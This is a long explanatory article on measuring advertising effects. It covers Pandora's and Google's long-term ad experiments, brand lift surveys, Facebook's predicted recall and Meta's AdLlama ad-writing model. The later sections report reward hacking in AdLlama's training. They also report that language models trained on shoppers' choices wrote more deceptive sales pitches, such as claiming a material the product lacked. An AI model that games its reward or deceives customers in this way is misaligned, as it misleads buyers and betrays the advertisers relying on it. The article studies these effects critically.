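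Google identified people by cookies, so the long-exposed group contained only people who kept their cookies for months, which may have biased the results. The researchers reply that such a bias would not explain why ad quality predicts what people learn. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) later used Google's design to study different densities of ads on LinkedIn.

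### Twenty-one months of ads on Pandora

Pandora, an American internet radio service, ran a longer test with much larger differences in the number of ads. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports on almost 35 million listeners between June 2014 and April 2016. Pandora randomly assigned listeners to nine groups and kept them there throughout. Each group had three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break.

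The heaviest schedule was meant to have four times as many ads as the lightest, but in practice it had just over twice as many, partly because Pandora often had no suitable ad to play and applied the schedules only in its mobile app. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of the ads people actually received, using only the differences in the number of ads that came from random assignment.

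More ads reduced the hours and days people listened, and the chance that they were still listening in the final month. The full experiment's estimate of listeners' sensitivity to ads was three times as large as a one-month test would have given. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, which draws on experience from 15 online platforms, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) add that the effects at Pandora after a year could be more than double those at two months, which is already a long test for the industry.

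Goli and colleagues suggest that listeners need time to notice a change in the number of ads and that listening is a habit that weakens gradually. A later Pandora experiment on more than seven million users had similar results. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports that the effect on listening took more than a year to settle, while the effect on paid subscriptions settled in under six months.

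The number of ads per hour mattered most to listeners, though for a given number they slightly preferred shorter, more frequent breaks. More ads also led more people to pay for the ad-free version. When Goli and colleagues analysed the data with standard methods that ignore the random assignment, their estimates instead implied that more ads would reduce subscriptions, and overstated how much ads reduce listening.

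The wrong answer on subscriptions may come from how Pandora sold ads. It sold them through contracts for particular audiences, such as men aged 25 to 44 in San Diego, and played music when nobody had bought the slot. If advertisers mostly want people who would never pay for radio, listeners who hear many ads will seldom subscribe, even though the ads make some of them more likely to.

People don't object to ads this strongly on every platform. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave 1,810 Facebook users a browser extension that hid 82% of the ads for some of them. Hiding the ads raised those users' time on Facebook by only 6%. Facebook users can easily scroll past an ad, whereas an audio ad stops the music. Sigerson and colleagues also report that short-run and long-run effects usually point in the same direction, so most short tests get the size of an effect wrong but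 its sign right.

### The seller's long run and the advertiser's

Google and Pandora sell ad space, and in the long run they want users to keep coming back and paying attention to ads. Neither company's study measured brand recall or attitudes toward brands. Pandora loses when a listener leaves, but an advertiser can still reach that person elsewhere. And because Pandora's listeners were reacting to all the ads they heard, the experiment doesn't show how many ads from a single advertiser are too many.

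Ads blindness matters more to the shop, because people who have learned to ignore ads will ignore its ads too. But the shop has little reason to prevent it. If the shop buys one in every hundred ads people see, about 99% of the harm from one of its disappointing ads falls on other advertisers. Google could make advertisers account for that harm by changing its auction, which no single advertiser can do.

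The shop could use Google's method to study its own brand. It could show two random groups the same number of ads, bunched together for one group and spread out for the other. It would then treat both groups identically and ask them about the shop some weeks later. Any difference in their answers would come from the schedule. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, detecting a 2-point difference in recall from a base of 20% would take about 6,300 survey answers from each group.

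## Surveys of recall and attitude, and Facebook's attempt to optimise for them

If clicks are a poor measure of memory, an advertiser could ask people whether they remember an ad and have the optimiser raise the number who say yes. Facebook and Google both built something like this, but survey answers are far scarcer than clicks, so neither company could simply replace clicks with them.

### How a brand lift study works

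Fan, Hesterberg and colleagues, in *Methods for Measuring Brand Lift of Online Ads*, describe the method Google used for YouTube ads. Together with Google's current guide for advertisers, their account gives these steps:

1. The advertiser names its brand and up to three competitors, and picks up to three questions, such as ad recall and favourability.
2. Google splits users at random. Fan and colleagues describe the same 70:30 split as in Google's display experiments. A larger holdout would give a more precise answer but cost more, because the ads that fill the gap usually carry lower bids.
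3. Google uses the same kind of simulated auction to find the people in each group who would see the ad, and marks them for a survey.
4. At least an hour later, a question appears in place of the ad before a YouTube video. Each person gets only one of the advertiser's questions, picked at random.
5. Google discards answers that come too quickly, since those people were probably clicking anything to reach their video. It adjusts for differences in age, gender, device and internet use, and then calculates the lift.

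The hour's delay is meant to exclude the impression an ad leaves for only a few moments, but an hour is still short for an advertiser who hopes people will remember the brand next year.

In one campaign that Fan and colleagues describe, 16.9% of people who could see the ad said they had recently seen video advertising for the brand, compared with 13.6% of the holdout group. The lift was 3.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.1. But people who answer surveys use YouTube more than other people and see the ad more often. When the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the lift for everyone the campaign reached, the estimate was 2.7 points, with a standard error of 1.6.

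Google counted both results as significant. It followed industry practice and used a one-sided test with a 10% risk of a false alarm, so one in ten ads with no effect would appear to work. The 2.7-point lift would not have been significant under the stricter 5% threshold that most researchers use.

Meta's studies work in much the same way, but with random groups of accounts, according to Meta's *Lift Study*. Fan and colleagues' version relied largely on cookies, so a person with a phone and a laptop could be in both groups. Meta's usual recall question asks whether people remember seeing an ad from the advertiser in the past two days. Meta treats a lift as significant if it is at least 2 points and has at least a 90% probability of being real, according to *Digital Health Communication and Vaccine Confidence in Mexico* (Muñoz Cordero, Romero Feregrino and colleagues, 2026).

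Athey, Grabarz and colleagues (2023), in *Digital public health interventions at scale*, point out a flaw in Meta's design. Meta randomly assigns people to the ad group or the holdout just before it would show the ad. It does not survey people in the ad group who then scroll past the ad or never reach it, but it cannot drop the matching people from the holdout.

Suppose half the shoe shop's audience would stop at its ad and half would scroll past. Those who stop are keener on running, and 24% of them would claim to remember the ad even if they had never seen it, compared with 16% of the others. The holdout survey includes both kinds of people, so its result is 20%. The survey of the ad group includes only those who stopped, so its result is 24% even if the ad did nothing, and the shop sees a lift of 4 points. Athey and colleagues found the two surveyed groups similar on the traits they could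 check, and adjusted for several of them, so the real bias is probably much smaller than in this example.

### People who remember ads they never saw

In the YouTube example, about one person in seven in the holdout group claimed to have seen advertising that Google had withheld from them. Some may have seen the brand's ads elsewhere, but people also guess. Robson argues in *Why Ad Recall Should Be a Distant Memory for Digital Advertisers* that advertisers should stop using recall altogether. She works for On Device, which sells brand surveys that use a different method. On Device's analysis of 2,000 studies found that ad recall was wrong 80% of the time. A brand's customers also claimed to remember its ads 3.1 times as often as other people did, although the two groups had seen the ads about equally often.

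Robson mainly criticises the use of recall to work out who saw an ad. Researchers who do this ask people whether they remember the ad, treat those who say yes as the exposed group, and compare their opinions with everyone else's. The brand's customers say yes more often, so the exposed group includes more people who already liked the brand, and the ad seems to have improved their opinion of it.

Google and Meta avoid this by choosing the groups at random. Each group then has about the same share of customers, and subtracting the holdout group's answers removes the false recall.

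Subtraction doesn't remove every effect of false recall, because an ad cannot win a "yes" from somebody who would have said yes anyway. If the ad leaves a memory in a share *m* of people, and a share *f* would claim to remember it regardless, then

*lift = m × (1 − f)*

provided that both kinds of people are equally likely to remember the ad. In the YouTube example, *f* is 13.6% and the lift is 3.3 points, so *m* is about 3.8%. Google reports this figure to advertisers as "headroom" lift. If the same ad were for a famous brand whose ads 60% of people claim to have seen, the lift would be only 1.5 points, and the advertiser would need more than nine times as many answers to detect it.

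A "yes" also doesn't always mean that somebody remembers the ad, because Google's question offers a list of brands and people who have forgotten the ad may still tick a name that feels familiar. If the ad made the name familiar, the lift is a real effect, though broader than memory of the ad. Surveys can also miss an effect. Digiday's *The problem with Web branding surveys* reports that a packaged-goods company surveyed people after a teaser campaign that never mentioned the brand's name, and found no brand lift.

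### 320,000 answers for fifty ads

To test 50 versions of its ad against a single holdout group, the shoe shop needs 51 groups. Detecting a 2-point lift takes 6,300 answers per group, or about 320,000 in total. The shop could reduce this to about 204,000 by making the holdout seven times as large as each of the other groups, but differences between the ads would then be harder to detect. And if none of the 50 ads had any effect, a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm would still flag two or three of them.

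The vaccine experiments that Athey and colleagues analysed, described below, collected an average of 1,861 answers each. The shop would need 172 times that many.

The shop would also have to buy at least $500,000 of advertising to run fifty one-question studies of the ordinary size with Google. Google does not charge for the survey, but an American advertiser must spend at least $10,000 in ten days to ask one question and $60,000 to ask three. A larger study, with three times as many answers, requires three times the minimum budget. Meta's American minimum was $30,000 per study in 2022, according to an earlier version of the vaccine paper, *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs* (2022).

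Spending more helps only up to a point, because people will answer only so many surveys. Google shows a viewer at most one survey a day and three a week, and accepts one answer per brand in a fortnight. Meta caps the number of answers per study, presumably for the same reason. All advertisers rely on the same limited willingness to answer, so if every optimiser learned from surveys, each would get fewer answers.

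Small samples also make the results hard to use. Suppose the shop spends $10,000 to reach 500,000 people, and 2,000 answers show a lift of 2 points. Google would report 10,000 "lifted users" at $1 each. But the 95% confidence interval for the lift runs from −1.5 to 5.5 points, so the true cost per lifted user could be as low as 36 cents, or the ad could have had no effect.

Surveys are therefore better suited to evaluating a campaign than to adjusting it while it runs. Measuring the lift from a whole campaign takes about 12,600 answers, or fewer if the lift is large, and the result can arrive after the budget is spent. An optimiser needs a result for every combination of ad and audience while it can still move the budget. Google's ordinary studies take 3 to 14 days, and Google recommends repeating them only at key moments, such as when the advertiser adds new ads.

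The shop can learn more from its answers by comparing features instead of whole ads. If 25 of the 50 ads show a runner and 25 show only a shoe, it can pool the answers for each group and detect a 2-point difference in recall with roughly 13,000 answers in total. It learns which kind of picture works better on average, though not which ad is best.

Comparing features one at a time can mislead when they interact. The economists Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker found an example in 2,892 survey experiments run by a brand research firm. Athey and colleagues summarise the result as an average rise in intention to buy of about 10% of its baseline. Goldfarb and Tucker examined whether each ad matched the subject of the website and whether it was obtrusive, for example by popping up over the page or playing sound. Each feature raised intention to buy when used alone, but ads with both did worse than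 ads with just one. A shop that tested the features separately would therefore adopt both and end up with a worse ad. The harm from combining them was greatest among people who had refused to state their income, which suggests that a targeted ad makes people think about their privacy when it also demands their attention.

### What 819 experiments on vaccine ads changed

Athey and colleagues' collection of 819 brand lift experiments shows how far ads on Facebook and Instagram can move attitudes, and how many survey answers are needed to measure the change. Between December 2020 and November 2021, 174 public health organisations ran these experiments, spending $39.4 million on ads about COVID-19 vaccines that reached 2.1 billion people. The collection includes nearly every such experiment on the two platforms in that period, so the researchers could not have picked only the successes.

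On average, the ads raised the share of favourable answers by 0.55 percentage points, from a baseline of 55.7%. If that average held for everyone the ads reached, about 11.6 million more people would answer favourably, at a cost of $3.41 per additional person. The effect varied with the question.

| What people said | Increase, in percentage points | Cost per person influenced |
|---|---|---|
| They know where to get a vaccine | 1.23 | $0.77 |
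| People whose opinion they value approve of vaccination | 0.81 | $1.00 |
| The vaccine is safe | 0.62 | $3.20 |
| The vaccine is effective | 0.45 (not significant) | $2.43 |
| The vaccine is important | 0.43 | $2.41 |
| The advertiser is a trustworthy source | 0.12 (not significant) | $11.69 |
| They are willing to get vaccinated | 0.10 (not significant) | $17.14 |

The ads changed knowledge most, probably because it is easier to tell somebody where a clinic is than to change their mind. Nielsen's brand surveys also showed larger lifts in recall than in favourability. The estimate for willingness is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.42 points, because only 40 experiments measured it. The ads could therefore have changed willingness as much as they changed the average belief.

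These ads had about a tenth of the relative effect that Goldfarb and Tucker found for commercial ads. This may be because most people in 2021 already had an opinion about COVID-19 vaccines, and firm views are much less common about purchases such as running shoes.

Single experiments revealed almost nothing, because one of average size could reliably detect only a shift of about 6 points, ten times the average effect. At the 10% level, 99 of the 819 experiments had significant results, when chance alone would produce about 82. Athey and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the results that passed the usual 5% test on the importance question were false alarms. For knowledge, where the effects were larger, the share was about a quarter. An optimiser that moved money between campaigns based on such surveys would mostly be responding to noise. After seeing a draft of the paper, Meta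 began granting more exceptions to its cap on answers.

One of the four authors worked for Meta, another was a contractor there, and a third had received research funding from it. These ties are a reason for some caution, but the average effect of half a point is too small to look like a result chosen to flatter the company.

### From answers to vaccinations

Athey and colleagues also estimated the ads' cost per extra vaccination. In American counties, they found that vaccination rates were about 6 percentage points higher where the share of favourable answers was 10 points higher. If the same relationship holds when an ad changes people's answers, each extra vaccination cost about $5.68, which is the $3.41 cost per extra favourable answer divided by 0.6.

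That condition may well not hold, as the researchers acknowledge. Counties with favourable opinions of vaccines also differ from others in politics, access to clinics and many other ways that an ad doesn't change. A person who moves from "not sure" to "probably safe" after seeing an ad may also be less likely to get vaccinated than a lifelong supporter of vaccines who gives the same answer.

Trials that counted vaccinations found no clear effect. *Persuasive COVID-19 vaccination campaigns on Facebook and nationwide vaccination coverage* describes ads by UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, that reached more than 110 million Facebook users in Ukraine, India and Pakistan and got 2.9 million clicks. In Ukraine, 12 provinces got ten weeks of ads and 12 got five, and the ads had no detectable effect on vaccination coverage. In Nigeria, *Randomised experimental evaluation of a social media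 campaign to promote COVID-19 vaccination* found that a campaign strengthened social norms in favour of vaccination and reduced hesitancy. A companion experiment found an increase in vaccination that was not statistically significant. Trials like these could easily miss an effect as small as the one Athey and colleagues measured, so they don't prove that the ads failed. But no experiment has confirmed the calculated figure of $5.68.

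### How Facebook predicted recall

Facebook responded to the shortage of survey answers by predicting them. By July 2016 it had opened a campaign objective called Brand Awareness to all advertisers. In *Brand Awareness*, an announcement on Facebook's developer blog, Yan (2016) explains that the optimiser was meant to raise ad recall lift using proxies it could measure immediately: how many people the ad reached and how much attention they gave it.

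Facebook measured attention to image ads by *dwell time*, how long a person stays on the ad, relative to that person's average time on other posts. These are invented figures for two people who see the shoe shop's ad.

| | Usual time on a post | Time on the ad | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast scroller | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 1.5 |
| Slow reader | 6 seconds | 4 seconds | 0.67 |

The slow reader spent longer on the ad than the fast scroller did, but less time than they usually spend on a post, while the fast scroller spent more time than usual. Comparing people with their own habits keeps the optimiser from simply sending ads to slow readers. But the ratio is unreliable for people with very low averages. Somebody who usually spends half a second on a post and is interrupted for three seconds while an ad is on screen gets a ratio of 6.

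Facebook used past brand surveys to estimate recall from attention. It knew how long people had looked at earlier ads and how many later said they remembered them, so it could apply the same relationship to a new campaign without surveying anyone. WeRSM's *What’s Estimated Ad Recall Lift And How Does Facebook Calculate It?* quotes Facebook's explanation that the calculation also allows for people who claim to remember ads they never saw. The result was an estimate of how many extra people would remember the ad if asked within two days. In the sample report Yan gives, the figure is 235,100 people, or 7.7% of those reached.

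Dwell time suits an optimiser much better than a survey does, because every impression yields a measurement within seconds. The optimiser gets millions of observations instead of the couple of thousand a survey would provide. In the terms of the m6d study, Facebook accepted some bias to greatly reduce variance. It warned advertisers that the estimate might be imprecise and recommended real polling for larger campaigns.

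Advertisers could also choose reach under the same objective. Facebook would then show the ad to as many different people as possible, by default no more than once a day to each person.

### From a pause in scrolling to a sale

An advertiser who uses this objective relies on a chain:

*dwell time → predicted recall → recall in a survey → attitude → sales*

The optimiser acts on dwell time, and the advertiser gets paid at the other end.

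The formula that predicts recall from dwell time is based on past ads, most of which nobody had selected for dwell time. Among those ads, a long look probably meant interest, and Google's finding that brand lift rises with time on screen supports this. An optimiser that searches for long looks will also find ones with other causes, such as small print, a puzzling picture or a person who has put the phone down. The old formula would predict recall in these cases too. Facebook could correct this by regularly surveying people who had seen ads under the new objective and updating the formula.

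Predicted recall can differ from recall measured in a survey because a formula that is right for the average campaign may be wrong for a particular one. Muñoz Cordero and colleagues, who belong to or work with the Mexican association that ran the ads, report on five vaccine campaigns in Mexico. Three ran over the same eight weeks in 2022, all with reach as the goal, and each reached between 21 and 22 million accounts. Their lifts in recall were 3.8, 2.6 and −0.6 points, and the campaign with the most impressions had the lowest lift. With surveys of the usual size, chance could account for much of that gap, but nobody could have predicted the lifts from the campaigns' reach.

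In Haynes's analysis of British campaigns, those that optimised for ad recall tended to reach older people who used Facebook more and already knew the brand. These people may also pause longest at the brand's ads. Robson's figures suggest that they are also the most likely to say they remember an ad, whether or not they saw it. If Facebook subtracts the same allowance for false recall from everyone, the optimiser will overvalue existing customers.

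Recall rose far more than attitudes did in another of the Mexican campaigns, the clearest case of the two diverging. Its ads reached 1.9 million women aged 18 to 44, who saw them nearly eight times each on average. Recall rose by 11.6 points, far more than chance would explain. Belief in the vaccine's safety rose by 2.4 points, and concern about side effects, a common reason for hesitating, changed by only 0.6. Repetition made the ads memorable but did little to reassure people. In the campaign where the measured change in recall was −0.6 points, belief that the vaccine was important rose by 3.2, though that contrast is small enough to be noise. People can absorb a message and forget where they saw it, so optimising for recall may also pass over ads that persuade.

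A change in attitude may not lead to a sale, because price, habit and whether the shop has the right size also matter. The vaccine trials show how hard it is to detect any change at this step, and Nielsen's evidence that brand measures predict sales was weak.

Small failures at each link can together lead to the wrong choice of ad. In an invented example, a shoe shop has one ad with a visual puzzle and another that plainly shows its shoes.

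| Extra people, compared with no ad | Puzzle ad | Plain ad |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to remember the ad | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Say in a survey that they remember it | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| Think better of the shop | 3,000 | 8,000 |
| Buy shoes within a year | 150 | 400 |

The optimiser only has data from the top row, so it favours the puzzle ad. A large enough brand lift study would reveal the mistake in the next row, if the shop could afford one. Optimising for clicks might have worked no better, since a puzzle attracts clicks too.

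### Recall goals at Meta today

Meta has since retired the Brand Awareness objective, as its *Bidding overview* notes, and merged it with Reach into an objective called Awareness. Recall is still available as one of three optimisation settings within Awareness, alongside reach and impressions, according to Meta's reference page of November 2026.

Jon Loomer's *Use Ad Recall Lift for engagement campaigns* reports that Meta now also offers its estimate of recall for campaigns that aim at likes and comments, with typical rates of 5% to 15%. Loomer, who writes about Meta's ads, suggests using it to check whether low-quality clicks are inflating the results. This is a modest and sensible use, because a campaign that optimises for clicks does not push dwell time up, so the relationship between dwell time and memory is more likely to still hold.

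Real surveys have also become easier to order. Advertisers once needed a Meta representative to set up a brand lift test, but Jon Loomer's *Brand Lift tests are now self-serve* reports that they can create one themselves. An advertiser with enough money could run its recall campaign with a holdout group and compare the survey results with Meta's estimate.

### Google's lift bidding

Google tried using survey answers directly to target ads. Its Maximize Lift bidding, which began in beta in 2018, worked only for YouTube ads that play before or during a video, and only alongside a brand lift study. The study asked people in the target audience whether they would consider the brand. According to Google's *About Maximize Lift bidding*, the software used their answers to find other people who might consider it, aiming to get the most extra consideration per dollar.

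Google told advertisers to expect a lower view-through rate than when bidding for views, because the software no longer targeted people who watch ads to the end. It added that an ad can raise brand lift even if people stop watching early. YouTube's own marketing team similarly found that its most-watched videos did not always have the highest brand lift.

Finding the people whom an ad will persuade takes many more answers than measuring its average effect. Suppose the shoe shop's ad raises consideration by 3 points among people under 40 and by 1 point among older people, from a baseline of 20% in both groups. Detecting the average lift of 2 points takes about 12,600 answers. Detecting the 2-point gap between the age groups takes four times as many, about 50,000, because each group's lift is estimated from only half the answers and the gap combines the errors of both estimates. Age is only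 one of many traits that an optimiser might test.

Predicting who will say yes is far easier, but software that did only this would repeat the mistake of the purchase optimisers that target people who are about to buy. Google could have eased the shortage of survey data by learning from many advertisers' surveys together, as Facebook did with its formula for recall.

Google withdrew Maximize Lift on 31 March 2022. At launch, Google had advertised that the product doubled the return on ad spending for a COVERGIRL mascara, according to Search Engine Land's *YouTube to drop Maximize Lift bidding*. When it ended, a spokesperson said Google had seen "some success" but wanted to focus on options that could scale and were closer to how advertisers want to buy. The spokesperson gave no figures, so the product may have raised lift but attracted too few customers. It required a brand lift study, a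 Google representative and a budget large enough for both. Customers also had to accept fewer completed views in exchange for an improvement that most of their surveys would have been too small to confirm.

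## A language model trained to write ads that get clicks: Meta's AdLlama

Survey answers are too scarce to guide an optimiser from day to day, but Meta has enough clicks to train both software that places ads and software that writes them. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that Meta trained to write ad text with a high click-through rate.

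AdLlama works inside Text Generation, a feature of Meta's ad-buying tool. An advertiser types an ad, and the model suggests other ways to word it. The advertiser can accept, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions of the text at once. Meta's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best.

Meta launched the feature in November 2023 with a simpler model. Meta trained Llama 2 Chat, a general-purpose language model, to imitate example ads. A larger model had produced these examples by following instructions to rewrite real ads, such as by shortening the text or turning it into a question. Meta later added examples written by human contractors. This kind of training teaches a model to write tidy ads, but the examples contain no information about which ads people click.

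### Learning from seven million pairs of ads

Jiang and colleagues first built a *reward model*, which scores any ad text on how well it should attract clicks. They then used those scores to retrain the model that writes the ads.

The data for the reward model came from advertisers who had tested several human-written versions of the same ad. The researchers kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions on Facebook. They matched texts that had run with the same picture, title and targeting, which gave them about 7 million pairs, and marked the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair as the winner.

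They fitted the reward model with a standard formula for contests between two sides:

*probability that text A beats text B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))*

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring text's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting it until its scores make the 7 million actual results as probable as possible.

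Meta also tried training a model to predict each text's click-through rate (CTR) directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts. CTR depends on much more than wording. An estate agent and a restaurant will get different rates whatever they write, and comparing two versions of one ad removes that difference.

On pairs it had not seen before, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Chance decides many of these contests, which limits how accurate any model can be. Suppose one text has a true CTR of 3% and another 3.15%. After 2,000 impressions each, the better text would be ahead only about 61% of the time, so a judge that always chose the better text would be marked wrong on about 39% of such pairs. With millions of pairs, a model can still learn which kinds of wording tend to win.

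A bias in the data would be harder to average out. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in CTR within a pair to the wording, because everything else about the ad is the same. But Braun and Schwartz showed that ads with the same targeting can still reach different people. If Meta's software showed one version to people who click on many ads, the reward model would learn to score that version's wording higher because of clicks that were due to the audience.

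### Rewards and penalties

The last stage used *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries things and shifts towards whatever earns a higher reward. The language model wrote new versions of real ads, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring text more likely. The algorithm maximised the average value of

*score − β × drift − α × length*

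- **Score** is the reward model's rating of the new text.
- **Drift** is how far the model has moved from the one it started as. For a single text, it is the logarithm of how many times likelier the new model is to write that text than the starting model was. If it is 100 times likelier, the drift is about 4.6. The average over everything the new model writes is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
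- **Length** is the number of tokens, which are words or parts of words.
- **β and α** set how heavily each penalty counts.

The researchers added the length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long. The reward model learned from ads written by people, so its scores for very different text are little better than guesses. The drift penalty, which is common in this kind of training, keeps the language model's output close to the kind of text the reward model can score. The figures in this table are invented, with β set to 0.1 and α to 0.01.

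| Text | Score | Drift | Length | Score after penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and ordinary | 1.0 | 0.5 | 40 | 0.55 |
| Long and ordinary | 1.4 | 1.0 | 120 | 0.10 |
| Short and strange | 1.6 | 12.0 | 40 | 0.00 |

The strange text has the highest score, but the short, ordinary one wins after the penalties.

The penalties did not fully solve the problem. As training went on, the scores kept rising, but the text eventually became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues attributed this to *reward hacking*, in which training exploits flaws in the reward model instead of improving the ads. This is an example of Goodhart's law within a single training run. They used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements to choose a version of the model from before the text deteriorated.

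The second reward model could catch text that exploited quirks of the first. But it was also trained only on CTR data, so it would give a high score to wording that gets real clicks even if that wording makes people think less of the brand. The drift penalty doesn't protect a brand's style either, because it keeps AdLlama close to the average style of the imitation model rather than the voice of any one advertiser.

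### The test with 34,849 advertisers

Between 16 February and 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the better of its two imitation models. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations in that time.

| | Imitation model | AdLlama | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTR, adjusted for differences between advertisers | about 3.1% | about 3.3% | 6.7% |
| CTR, total clicks divided by total impressions | 3.04% | 3.44% | 13% |
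| Ad variations per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 | 18.5% |

The adjusted increase in CTR is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 13%. AdLlama probably gets more clicks than the imitation model, but how many more is uncertain. The test had no group without a text generator, so it doesn't show whether either model writes better ads than people do.

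Advertisers in both groups made about the same number of ads, but those with AdLlama ran more versions of each. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra versions also gave Meta's delivery system more to choose from, which could raise CTR even if the average text were no better, so some of the 6.7% increase may not come from better writing.

Jiang and colleagues describe the gain as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they measured clicks, not purchases. They acknowledge that CTR is a proxy for the true goal, conversions per impression, and say they used it because conversions are too sparse. The same trade-off between bias and variance led the m6d team to train on site visits. Even with a 6.7% rise in CTR, an advertiser would make fewer sales per impression if the share of clicks that lead to a purchase fell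 by more than 6.3%, which could happen if the extra clickers were less interested in buying.

The results also cover only direct-response ads. The researchers left out brand ads because AdLlama is meant to increase engagement, which is not what those ads are for. They add that the model did not optimise for creativity or for following an advertiser's instructions about tone, and that ads which perform well may be less creative.

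But direct-response ads also affect what people think of a brand. Suppose the shoe shop is known for its dry humour, and AdLlama rewrites its ads as urgent appeals to buy now. More people might click, but others might find the shop pushy. Or the new wording might be clearer, so that it gets more clicks and is easier to remember. The test neither shows nor rules out harm to brands, because nobody asked the people who saw the ads about the brands.

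Advertisers had to approve every text, and they accepted more of AdLlama's than of the imitation model's, which suggests that AdLlama's text was not obviously off-brand. But advertisers can't tell from reading a text whether customers will remember it next month. All five researchers worked for Meta when they did the study.

### Models that learn to please simulated shoppers

A model that learns from an audience's reactions may also learn to mislead it. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) tested this with sales pitches, election speeches and social media posts. In its headline result for sales, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing.

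The experiment used two small language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and descriptions of electronics sold on Amazon. Each model wrote two pitches for each product, with instructions to stay true to the description. Twenty simulated shoppers then read both pitches and chose which product to buy. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, generated all the shoppers' choices using short character sketches, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

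El and Zou trained each model in two ways. One method taught it to write more like the pitches that most shoppers chose. The other also taught it to predict the shoppers' comments. They then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on 1,024 new products. "Sales" here means the share of contests that the trained model won. A model that had learned nothing would win 50%.

| Model and training | Contests won | Pitches flagged as deceptive before training | After training | Relative increase |
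|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, chosen pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama, chosen pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Qwen, chosen pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, chosen pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | 39.6% |

The headline combines the 6.3 in the first row with the 14.0% in the second, although they come from different training methods. The 6.3 means 6.3 percentage points above an even split, not a 6.3% rise in revenue.

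El and Zou used a larger model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each pitch was deceptive. They gave it the product description and the pitch, and asked whether the pitch recommended, justified or played down conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive, wording they based on American consumer law. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case made no claim about its material. After training with comments, the model described the case as soft, flexible silicone, which the product description never mentioned. El and Zou checked 20 pitches by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 18.

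The 14.0% increase is fragile. Averaged over three runs of the GPT-4o check, the number of flagged pitches rose from about 23 to 27 out of 1,024. The whole increase comes from one run. In the other two, GPT-4o flagged exactly the same share of pitches before and after training.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with shoppers defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Llama trained with comments then won 57.1% of its contests, and its share of flagged pitches rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. The wider pattern is more convincing, because flagged pitches became more common in all eight comparisons across the two kinds of shopper, though several of the increases were small enough to be noise. Training on shoppers' choices probably makes pitches somewhat more deceptive, but over 96% still passed the check. Deception may not explain the extra sales. With the first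 kind of shopper, Qwen's share of flagged pitches rose by 40% or more, but its sales barely increased. With the second kind, the share rose by less than 10%, and Qwen won 54% to 58% of its contests.

Simulated shoppers might simply like the writing style of other language models. El and Zou therefore asked 38 people to compare pitches that Llama wrote for 49 products before and after training with comments. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to its result with simulated shoppers. This is good evidence that the training made the pitches more appealing to people too.

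But neither the people nor the simulated shoppers paid for anything or received a product. A real customer who opens the parcel and finds a hard plastic case can return it, leave a bad review and avoid the brand afterwards. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise false claims, which might reduce the problem. A model would learn from those penalties only if its training data included returns or later purchases. AdLlama's training data included neither, because it recorded clicks, which happen before the customer has seen the product. Jiang and colleagues measured clicks and tool use, so their results don't show whether AdLlama's text was accurate.

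### Automated ad-making in late 2026

AdLlama only reworded text that an advertiser had already written. By June 2026, Meta was testing a tool that identifies which of an advertiser's ads are performing well, generates new ones based on them and tests the results (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*). This resembles the repeated training that Jiang and colleagues suggested as a next step for AdLlama, which had learned from a single batch of past ads. Repeating the process lets the software adapt to new trends, but small departures from a brand's style can also build up from one round to the next.

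PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reports that more than 8 million advertisers use Meta's generative tools. Meta was preparing to use product data such as titles and prices to assemble the best-performing ad for each viewer. MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) describes another Meta tool that makes different versions of a video by changing its length, sound, captions or ending. Google's Demand Gen campaigns can similarly turn still images into video, according to The Keyword.

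For *delivering* these ads, advertisers can choose the usual targets, including ad recall at Meta. The Keyword reports that Google has added an option to optimise for organic growth, generally meaning attention the advertiser hasn't paid for. Choosing a target for *writing* the ads is less straightforward. If Meta's new tool judges performance by the campaign's goal, an advertiser who chose recall would get new ads modelled on those with the highest estimated recall, while one who chose clicks would get something closer to AdLlama. Meta still promotes its tools partly by the clicks they bring. According to Social Media Today, Meta says that campaigns with AI-generated backgrounds had an 11% higher click-through rate on average.

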